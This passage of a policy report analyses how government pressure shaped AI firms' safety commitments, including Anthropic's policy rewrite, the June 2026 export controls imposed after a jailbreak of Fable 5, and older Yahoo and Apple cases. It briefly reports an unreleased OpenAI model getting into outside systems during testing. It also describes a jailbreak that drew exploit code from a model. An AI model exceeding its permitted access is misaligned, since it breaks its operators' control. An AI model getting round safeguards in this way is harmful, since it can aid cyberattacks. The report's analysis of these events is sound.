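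Karnofsky works for Anthropic and favoured the change, so his account isn't independent. It also gives the date of his proposal but not of the board's decision, so the Pentagon could still have affected when Anthropic published the policy or how willing the directors were to approve it. A company might also prefer to announce an unpopular change while the press is busy with something else, though there is no evidence that Anthropic did this.

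The progress of Anthropic's own models may also explain the timing. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold of being able to do a junior researcher's job, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". The next threshold would have required ASL-4 security. Regardless of what the Pentagon wants, a company has a strong reason to rewrite its policy if its models are approaching a threshold that requires something it can't build.

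This explanation isn't especially flattering to Anthropic, and it points to a problem with the old policy that GovAI described as a perverse incentive. Crossing a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason to decide that its models hadn't crossed it.

The rewrite also left the two disputed usage restrictions unchanged, so Pentagon pressure is an unlikely cause. A pause might have mattered to the military indirectly, because a supplier that stops training has no new models to sell. But the rewrite would have been an odd concession to the Pentagon, and Amodei publicly refused its actual demand two days later.

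Anthropic's rewrite of its policy fits the first prediction from economic theory, that burdensome voluntary commitments weaken when the threat of regulation recedes, while commitments backed by law last longer. Anthropic dropped its most burdensome promise and expanded its reporting. GovAI noted that the new Risk Reports contain broadly the same information that California law and the EU's code of practice call for. But competition alone could have produced the same pattern, since publishing reports hurts a developer much less than falling behind. The evidence that federal policy played a part is therefore largely Anthropic's own statement.

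### Whether the new policy is weaker overall

GovAI was critical at first but became more favourable after studying the text. The strongest objection was that the pause promise had made releasing a dangerous model more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. If Anthropic concludes in a Risk Report that the danger is unacceptably high but justifies releasing the model anyway, that won't provoke the same reaction as a broken promise. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. Version 3.0 requires outside review of a report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

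In the policy's favour, GovAI preferred an open change to a quiet use of the exception. It had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and a promise that a company won't keep can mislead the public and other developers. The new reports also cover models that Anthropic uses internally but hasn't released, and such models can cause harm before any customer has access to them.

Whether the policy became weaker therefore depends on how likely Anthropic was to pause. If it would have paused, the public lost an important protection. If it would have used the exception instead, the public lost mainly the political effort that using it would have required, and gained more information. The texts don't show which it would have done, because Anthropic never had to choose.

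### Revisions in both directions

Anthropic began loosening and tightening its policy in 2024, before the February rewrite that gets most of the attention. The table draws on the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, and on GovAI's history of the exception for rivals.

| Date | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; broader exception if rivals lack safeguards | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
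| March 2025 | No longer promises to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | None |
| February 2026 | Unconditional pause removed | Regular Risk Reports and published safety goals |
| April 2026 | None | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
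| July 2026 | Fewer employees must receive the complete Risk Reports | Anthropic must disclose when it removes material from the public version |

A simple count of these changes would be misleading, because they differ greatly in importance. Removing the pause matters more than disclosing redactions. Some changes are also hard to classify. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified its threshold for AI that automates research. If progress from other causes fell by half and AI tools doubled what remained, the overall pace would be unchanged, so the model wouldn't cross the threshold under the new wording. Anthropic's reason was that the threshold should mark the start of a dramatic acceleration. A critic could equally say that the company had made the threshold harder to cross.

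The company loosened its policy three times before the Pentagon dispute. The April 2026 changes, made less than two months after Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, gave the Trust new powers over outside review. If government threats were the main influence on the policy, one would expect it to have loosened most after the threats became severe.

Anthropic also added a statement that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its specific promises don't cover. The company called this a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. The statement commits Anthropic to very little, yet the company did delay training its next model in November 2026, nine months after removing the firm promise, so the written policy was a poor guide to what it would do.

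### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's equivalent policy began partly as a response to governments. AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* summarises an update that the company published in October 2023 for the UK's AI Safety Summit. The update described OpenAI's progress on the promises it had made to the White House that July, and its development of a Preparedness Framework for the most serious risks. Government attention seems to have encouraged a stricter written commitment, or at least an earlier one. But Anthropic had published its own policy a month before the update, and says this encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to follow, so OpenAI may have been responding to both governments and Anthropic.

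In April 2025 OpenAI revised the framework to let itself adjust the requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

The Trump administration had been in office for three months and had made its dislike of AI regulation clear, but no official is known to have asked for the change. The clause closely resembles the exception that Anthropic broadened in October 2024, under President Biden. Both companies were worried about rivals, and OpenAI could copy Anthropic's example. The clause allowed OpenAI to lower its requirements, but its adoption doesn't show that the company did. Google loosened its commitments more directly in February 2025, when it deleted its weapons pledge.

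OpenAI later separated its legal duties from its voluntary ones, much as Anthropic had. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet California law and the EU's code of practice. The older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and includes practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI says the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently and that it will keep changing the voluntary one. This separation makes future comparisons easier. If the voluntary document weakens while the legal one stays the same, the law probably kept the legal one from weakening too.

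In August 2026, OpenAI announced tighter controls on its research systems after an unreleased model got into outside systems during internal cybersecurity tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and began rewriting its safety rules.

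In November OpenAI described the new requirements in a post called *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough. The company must also review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It said these requirements were slowing its releases, so they have a commercial cost.

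The break-in is the most likely cause, because the new rules directly address what went wrong. A model had reached systems it shouldn't have, and OpenAI restricted network access. The safety accord that OpenAI signed with Trump on 29 September was much more general, and the company had announced its first measures six weeks earlier. Still, a serious accident also makes a strict law more likely, and Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's theory predicts that companies will then tighten their own rules to forestall it. Political pressure may therefore have added to the effect of the accident.

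Anthropic also gave weak federal support for regulation as a reason to promise less on its own, whereas OpenAI has promised to work with other developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support" and to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Cooperation and advocacy require much less of a company than stopping training unilaterally, so this difference doesn't show that OpenAI was more willing to make sacrifices.

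### How Wang and colleagues scored the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues assessed whether companies had kept the eight commitments they made to the White House in 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on each, based on what the companies had published by 31 December 2024.

The seventh commitment, on research into risks to society, shows how this worked. The researchers split it into four questions:

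- Does the company empower its trust and safety teams?
- Does it advance AI safety research?
- Does it take steps to protect privacy?
- Does it take steps to protect children?

A company scored one point for each question if its own publications gave enough evidence, and zero if they didn't. A company that documented the first three but published nothing about children would get three out of four, or 75 per cent. Having no half points made disagreements between scorers easier to settle, but a company with a thorough programme could get the same mark as one that had barely done enough.

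The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13 per cent. The six highest-scoring companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Each scored at least 60 per cent.

Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher, but this doesn't show that signing changed their behaviour. The first signatories included the largest developers, which had more staff working on safety and more reason to publish their work. Some commitments also suited these developers better. For example, a promise to protect model weights means little for a company that mostly uses other companies' models. Wang and colleagues recommended that governments tailor future commitments to each company's role.

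The worst result was on securing those weights, where the average score was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The three indicators for this commitment covered cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. Of the 48 possible points across all companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI together earned about eight, and the other companies earned none.

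### Why missing evidence isn't a broken promise

A zero means the researchers didn't find enough published evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Of the eight commitments, only the sixth, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about what they were doing. A company with excellent security might not describe it publicly, because the description could help an attacker. Some companies may also have given governments information that they weren't free to make public.

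The scores can also be too high. Wang and colleagues used only what companies said about themselves, and excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis. This treated the companies equally, but it let each one raise its score by publishing more. Companies earned points for describing a practice convincingly, whether or not it worked.

The low score on security is therefore weaker evidence of bad conduct than a low score on public reporting would be, but it is good evidence that the public couldn't check whether most signatories had kept the promise. A company that had stopped protecting its weights, perhaps because the government had lost interest, would have looked the same as one that protected them but never described how.

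People inside a company can find lapses that outsiders would struggle to detect. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and reported several of these. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as giving it several attempts or letting it reason step by step. Others weren't designed to show the safety margin that the policy required between a model's measured ability and the danger threshold. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk.

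The company then changed some of the rules it had failed to meet. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter one led to rushed work, and dropped the fixed safety margin because its methods couldn't measure one reliably. Both reasons are plausible, but an auditor who checked the following year's conduct against the new text could have found full compliance even if that conduct breached the old rules. When a company can rewrite its own policy, auditors need to check the old version as well as the current one.

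### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul organised by the British and South Korean governments. They included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, as well as companies from China and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

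This commitment was more precise than most of the White House commitments, and its first part is easy to check. In March 2026 GovAI counted 12 companies with such frameworks, including Anthropic. On that count, at least four of the original 16 signatories still had none a year after the deadline. Unlike a zero in Wang and colleagues' audit, a missing framework is a broken promise, because the signatories had promised to publish one.

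The promise not to develop a dangerous model is much harder to audit. Each company sets its own threshold, so it can comply by setting a high one, and it usually runs the tests that decide whether a model has crossed it. The Seoul text also made no exception for careless rivals. Anthropic said in version 2.2 that its policy helped to satisfy the Seoul commitments, but that version already had such an exception, and version 3.0 makes most of the company's promises to delay depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 clause raises the same problem. Both companies have reserved the right to act in ways that the Seoul text appears to rule out, though they could argue that they haven't broken the promise because they haven't yet developed a model whose risks are intolerable.

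No government has penalised a signatory for this. The British government helped obtain the promises but had no power to enforce them, and the American administration that took office in 2025 had little interest in doing so.

### Using an audit to test for political pressure

Wang and colleagues' evidence ends three weeks before Trump's second inauguration, so the audit can't show whether companies kept fewer promises once the government stopped asking about them. Researchers could use it as a baseline by scoring the same companies again on the same 30 indicators to see which scores have fallen.

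The pattern of scores across companies and commitments would be more informative than the average score. If scores fell on commitments that no law requires but held steady where California or the EU now requires disclosure, that would support the theory that voluntary promises weaken when the threat of regulation recedes. If they fell mainly at companies seeking Pentagon contracts, the government's role as a customer would be a likelier cause. If they fell at all companies soon after a leading developer loosened its policy, that would suggest the others were imitating it.

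Each result would still have other explanations. The companies that want Pentagon contracts are also the largest and compete most directly with one another, so competition could produce the same fall. A company might also publish less about its security because attackers had become more capable, even as it protected its weights better. An auditor would need access to the company's internal records to tell whether its conduct had changed or only its disclosure. Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators that kind of access in September 2026, but for judging the safety of models. An evaluator could report that a safeguard had disappeared without learning who wanted it removed.

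## The June 2026 export controls and pressure for stricter safeguards

In June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models after officials heard that testers had found a way around the safeguards on one of them. The government wanted those safeguards changed and argued for restraint. Anthropic, though known for caution, thought the problem was minor and defended the release.

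### Officials' doubts before the launch

In April Anthropic had given an earlier version of Mythos to 12 American technology and financial firms through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. About 40 software companies soon joined. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that the administration later approved a list of 111 more organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 others, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China.

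The White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls over access by a foreign organisation with Chinese ties. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic says the company ended the access without any such threat. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The weakness that testers found in June may therefore have triggered the order without being its only cause.

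### From release to shutdown, 9–12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said only that Anthropic had notified officials several times and they hadn't objected.

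Researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic about it. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials on another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy did so that day and added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every developer's frontier models. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

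Accounts of Friday 12 June differ on how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and wouldn't describe the threat. Both accounts may be partly true, but if the earlier talks took place, Anthropic must have known roughly what the call was about.

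At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required government permission before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States, under threat of civil and criminal penalties. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, because the government treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

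### The administration's case

According to the Miami Herald, David Sacks, by then an outside adviser, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused". Sacks also said the government had imposed the controls reluctantly (Fortune, 2026). The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes a White House official who described the controls as a last resort after "begging them for hours to work with us".

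Anthropic had said that models as capable as Mythos were too dangerous to release without safeguards, so the case for releasing Fable 5 depended on its safeguards working. When a credible tester got past them, nobody could be sure on the first day that the same method wouldn't get something more dangerous out of the model, and a cautious company might have suspended it while finding out. Anthropic also wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models, which made it awkward to insist on its own judgment about this one.

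Anthropic declined to withdraw the model voluntarily, but the evidence that it refused to fix the model is much weaker. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company's first position was that there was no real problem, while the source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the issue.

### Anthropic's case

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had revealed only a few simple, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

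Anthropic's later tests supported this, though it ran them itself. All eight other models it named, including two from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report, which was code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic's first statement hadn't mentioned that code, which made the finding look milder than it was.

Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and said the researchers had asked the kind of questions software defenders normally ask. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter making a similar argument.

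Anthropic's wider argument depended on the difference between narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a particular behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. It said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and that every developer's safeguards were vulnerable to narrow ones. It wrote that treating each narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

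That follows if officials apply the rule to every model, but an administration official told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. By that standard, a developer would risk a recall only once its models matched Mythos. The leading developers were all moving toward that level, so Anthropic's objection would still apply to the rest of the industry soon.

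Anthropic also objected to the procedure. The order gave no details of the danger, and Anthropic wanted Congress to create a transparent process based on technical facts. Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who had analysed OpenAI's Pentagon contract, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". He said it relied on powers not designed for publicly accessible AI systems and might also raise First Amendment problems, because courts have treated published computer code as speech. Those doubts remained unresolved because Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the government lifted the controls in less than three weeks.

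### What changed before access returned

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington for talks by 14 June, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer knows how to build.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). He lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but returned first, to a limited set of American organisations, so officials evidently cared about who could use the models as well as how well the safeguards worked.

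Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the main technical change, a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to a less capable model. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department had forced the withdrawal of a model whose safeguards its own experts rated highly.

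Anthropic also made four broader commitments:

- It will give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards.
- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary industry standard.

Some of this continued work that had begun almost two years earlier, so the order can't have prompted all of it. Anthropic was also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave users abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, worked for many kinds of attack, took little skill to use or was easy to discover. Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first criterion if, as Anthropic's tests indicated, weaker models could do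 the same things.

The pressure clearly changed the safeguards, but the classifier probably improved safety only slightly. Blocking a technique in Fable 5 does little to stop an attacker who can get the same result from another model. Early government access may matter more, because it lets outside testers look for serious weaknesses before the public can use the model.

### The voluntary framework for access before release

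Ten days before the export controls, Trump had signed an executive order on testing powerful models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* told agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. It works in three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of the model's cyber abilities.
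2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licensing requirement. Its terms were also milder than those of an earlier draft. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the draft that the White House rejected in May allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials had wanted 14.

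Fortune (2026) reported that the leading developers agreed to the unpublished framework in August. A source told Axios that the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). In October, Conner was still asking which models the framework covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

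The new approach affected OpenAI before the framework existed. Two White House offices asked the company to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. A source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI launched it on 26 June to about 20 partners. According to The Decoder, Altman told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis".

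OpenAI said GPT‑5.6 Sol didn't reach the "critical" threshold for cyber risk in its Preparedness Framework. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request, and that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default". It also attributed the phased release to its uncertainty about what the model could do.

Altman was clearer in public, where he called the limited preview "bad news" and said it had replaced a planned open launch. Companies seldom say what they would have done without government pressure, so his statement is unusually good evidence that a request changed a release. The change was temporary, as the administration cleared a broad launch in July.

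### Why analysts call it licensing

Under a licensing system, a company needs permission to act and risks punishment for acting without it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the June order, despite its wording, had created an involuntary version of this. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the administration's steps together amounted to licensing, though it accepted that no single step did. The export controls showed what could happen to an uncooperative developer, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to a request that had no legal force.

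OpenAI probably had reasons besides fear for accepting the limits. It had been discussing the model with the administration since before Anthropic's shutdown, and it hoped cooperation would bring a quicker general release. But the limits were more severe than OpenAI had expected, and it accepted them just after seeing Anthropic lose its best products overnight.

In a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official responded to the licensing accusation by saying that the government doesn't approve releases, that testing is voluntary and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The executive order's text supports this. An article in the legal journal Just Security argued that the administration couldn't lawfully impose a permit system without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop it if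 it tried.

The official's reply is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's statement, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that his department had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Courts also offer limited protection, because a developer has to sue first, and one with a finished model may prefer to negotiate. On balance, "licensing in practice" fairly describes what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June and July, but it less clearly describes the framework adopted in August. A good test would be what happened to a developer that released a covered model without taking part.

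Critics of the system want different things. The Center for American Progress conceded that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but feared that secret rules would let a president favour friendly companies. A second article in Just Security argued that the order's main flaw was leaving review before release voluntary, which allowed developers to decline to take part. The Atlantic Council article called for published criteria and warned that companies may tell government testers less if what they disclose can lead to a ban.

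### Comparison with the Pentagon dispute

| | Pentagon dispute | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Drop two usage restrictions | Fix a safeguard or withdraw the model |
| Final deadline | Three days, after months of talks | 90 minutes, by Anthropic's account |
| Business at risk | Government work and dealings with military contractors | Its newest models, for customers everywhere |
| Anthropic's response | Refused and sued | Disagreed but complied |
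| Result | Kept the restrictions and lost the Pentagon's business | Tightened the safeguards and restored Fable 5 after 19 days |

The decision rule from the section on economic theory predicts this difference. In June, refusing would have hurt Anthropic far more, because the order reached its private customers at once and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic also had less reason to refuse. Blocking more cybersecurity requests annoyed some users but, unlike allowing mass surveillance, didn't violate any principle that the company had publicly defended.

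The episode therefore fits the prediction that threats to private business win concessions before a court rules. It can't confirm that prediction, because Anthropic might have agreed to stricter safeguards under a much smaller threat.

### One policy, separate agencies or hostility

Some observers thought the export controls were a continuation of the Pentagon feud. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* included the view that officials weren't seriously frightened by the model and were using the law to hurt a company they disliked. Officials' complaints about Anthropic's manner give this view some support. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that, if perfect safeguards were impossible, the solution might simply be a change of attitude. Officials also resented Anthropic's use of an outside expert they considered a "radical Democrat".

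But hostility doesn't explain the treatment of OpenAI, whose chief executive sat beside Trump at a summit in France nine days before GPT-5.6 came out. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) concluded from the GPT-5.6 request that the government had not singled Anthropic out. The timing strengthens his point, because an official said on 13 June, before any reports of the request to OpenAI, that any model at Mythos's level would have to go through the administration.

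The government still treated OpenAI more gently, making a request before launch instead of issuing an order afterwards. This was partly because Fable 5 was already public and OpenAI agreed to wait. Lingering distrust from Glasswing and the Pentagon dispute may explain the rest, although Sacks and a White House official both denied any link to that dispute.

Different officials ran the two disputes, with Hegseth and Michael leading the first and Lutnick and Bessent prominent in the second. The Commerce Department had a testing agreement with Anthropic even as the Pentagon called the company a supply chain risk. But the two sides weren't entirely separate, because the National Security Agency, which wanted the export controls, is part of the Pentagon. Officials and advisers also disagreed on policy. Sacks defended the action against Anthropic, but by late June he was warning that restricting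 access to advanced models endangered the country's AI strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

The two demands were nonetheless compatible, because a government can want unrestricted use of a model for itself and strict limits on everyone else's access. Officials in both disputes also rejected the idea that Anthropic should have the final say on a question of national security, an attitude they could share without coordinating. The most likely explanation for the June controls is that officials were really concerned about the most capable models, and their distrust of Anthropic made the response faster and harsher than the finding alone would have justified.

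## Earlier cases involving Yahoo, Apple, Google and Microsoft

The AI disputes of 2026 are too recent to show whether a company that keeps a restriction after the first threat will still have it years later. Older disputes between governments and technology companies are more useful for that. Yahoo and Apple tried to keep customers' data from investigators, and Google and Microsoft had to decide what to supply to armed forces.

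### Yahoo and the surveillance orders of 2007–2008

Yahoo argued that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, required a judge to approve an individual warrant before the company gave American intelligence agencies a customer's communications. This was a legal position rather than a published promise.

The Protect America Act of August 2007 let the attorney general and the director of national intelligence order companies, without individual warrants, to help monitor people whom the government reasonably believed to be abroad. Yahoo refused to comply, and in November the government asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works largely in secret, to compel it. The court ruled for the government on 25 April 2008, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

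Yahoo asked the court to suspend its ruling while the company appealed. The Department of Justice responded with the *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt*, which asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. At that rate Yahoo would have owed $1.75 million after one week, about $26 million after four and $7.2 billion after twelve. The NZ Herald noted that the last figure was roughly Yahoo's entire revenue for 2008.

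The court refused the suspension on 9 May. Yahoo began handing over data within days while it continued its appeal, which it lost on 22 August. If the court had approved the fine and Yahoo had held out until then, it would have owed about $57 billion, more than any company could pay to wait for an appeals court's ruling.

The government had a serious case. The director of national intelligence told the court that terrorists used Yahoo and that further delay could do great harm, because the agencies couldn't get the terrorists' messages anywhere else (Yost (2014), in *U.S. threatened Yahoo with daily fine if it did not comply*). The Justice Department later pointed out that it had sought penalties only after Yahoo had lost in court and still not complied. By contrast, the government blacklisted Anthropic before any court had considered the dispute.

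Yahoo had no public support because the case was secret. The company couldn't tell its users that it was resisting, and the version of the appeal ruling that the court published in January 2009 didn't name it. But ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine* reported that, with the court's permission, officials showed documents from the case to other technology companies to persuade them to hand over data. A government can therefore make an example of one company without publicity, as long as the companies that might resist next hear about it.

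The public learned of Yahoo's role only after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked details of American surveillance in 2013. Yahoo asked the court to unseal the case that June and released more than 1,500 pages in September 2014. It released more in May 2016, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*. The government had originally scheduled its request to fine Yahoo for declassification in 2033.

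By then Yahoo had apparently become less willing to fight. In 2015 it built software to search all its customers' incoming email for a set of characters specified by American intelligence, according to former employees cited in The Christian Science Monitor's *Yahoo secretly scanned emails for US government*. Executives reportedly thought fighting the order was futile (Hackett (2016), *What to Make of Yahoo's Email-Scanning Allegations*). The earlier defeat could explain that view, though nobody involved has said so publicly. Fortune (2016) reported that the scanning stopped after Yahoo's security team discovered it.

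The 2008 case still affects other companies. Congress replaced the Protect America Act with Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, adding some safeguards that the appeals court had considered important. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but its existing orders remain in force until March 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) cites the 2008 litigation, in which the lower court held that orders can outlast the law that authorised them. A company that refuses to comply could still be fined $250,000 a day, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026).

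Officials still worry that companies might refuse. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress in November 2026 that it should renew the law soon to prevent this. The government evidently thinks its position is weaker without a current statute, even though it won in court.

### Apple and the FBI, 2016

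Apple built its restriction into the iPhone. From 2014, the phone's software encrypted most of its contents with a key that depended on the owner's passcode, which Apple didn't know. The phone made users wait longer after repeated wrong guesses, and owners could set it to erase its data after ten wrong guesses.

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them, Syed Farook, had used for work, but couldn't unlock it. On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge, Sheri Pym, ordered Apple to write software that would let the FBI enter passcode guesses by computer, without the delays between guesses or the automatic erasure after too many wrong ones. At about 80 milliseconds a guess, a computer could then try all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in under 14 minutes. The FBI needed Apple's help because an iPhone accepts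 only system software that Apple has signed.

The judge relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their work. The request appeared narrow. The government had a warrant, Farook's employer owned the phone and consented to the search, and Apple could restrict the software to that one device and keep it on its own premises. Apple answered that once it had written the software, other prosecutors and foreign governments would demand it too. Its fear was reasonable, since American prosecutors were already seeking help with about a dozen other phones.

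Public criticism added to the legal pressure. The Justice Department accused Apple of protecting its marketing strategy. On 19 February Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, called for a boycott of Apple until it gave in. He held no office and couldn't punish the company, and there is no sign that his call changed its position.

Apple publicly refused the FBI's demand. Its chief executive accepted in *Customer Letter* (Cook, 2016) that the FBI's intentions were good, but wrote that it would be wrong for the government to "force us to build a backdoor into ...". He soon asked the government to withdraw the demand and leave the question to Congress (Zillman, 2016, *Apple's Tim Cook Says the iPhone Encryption Debate Should Shift to Congress*). Anthropic made a similar appeal to Congress ten years later. Both companies objected partly because officials were using an old or general power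 for something legislators had never considered.

On 29 February another magistrate judge, James Orenstein in New York, ruled for Apple in a drug case involving a different iPhone. He held that the All Writs Act didn't let courts give the government a power that Congress had considered and declined to grant. His ruling didn't bind the California court, but it showed that Apple's argument was credible.

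No higher court settled the disagreement. The day before a March hearing in California, the government said somebody outside the FBI might have a way into Farook's phone. A week later it said it had got into the phone, and it withdrew the case. In April it dropped its appeal in New York because someone had supplied the passcode.

The government had told the California court that it couldn't get into the phone without Apple's help. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that one FBI unit had begun asking outside vendors for help only days before the government applied for the order, although one vendor had already done most of the work needed to unlock the phone. The inspector general also found that an official in another unit was disappointed to lose the chance to set a precedent with a court ruling against Apple.

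Apple kept its phone encryption and strengthened it in later versions. In 2020 the attorney general pressed Apple to help unlock two phones used by a gunman at a naval base in Florida, but the FBI again got into them without new software from the company.

Private pressure may have been more effective. Reuters reported in January 2020 that Apple had dropped a plan to give users fully encrypted iCloud backups about two years earlier, after the FBI objected. Reuters couldn't establish exactly why, and one former employee gave another possible reason, that customers might lock themselves out of their data. If the FBI did influence the decision, Apple privately gave way on backups soon after publicly refusing to do so on phones. Apple introduced the feature in December 2022 as Advanced Data Protection.

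### Britain and Apple's encrypted iCloud data, 2025–2026

Advanced Data Protection creates and stores encryption keys on users' devices instead of Apple's servers, so Apple can't read the protected data even when a court orders it to. Users have to turn the feature on.

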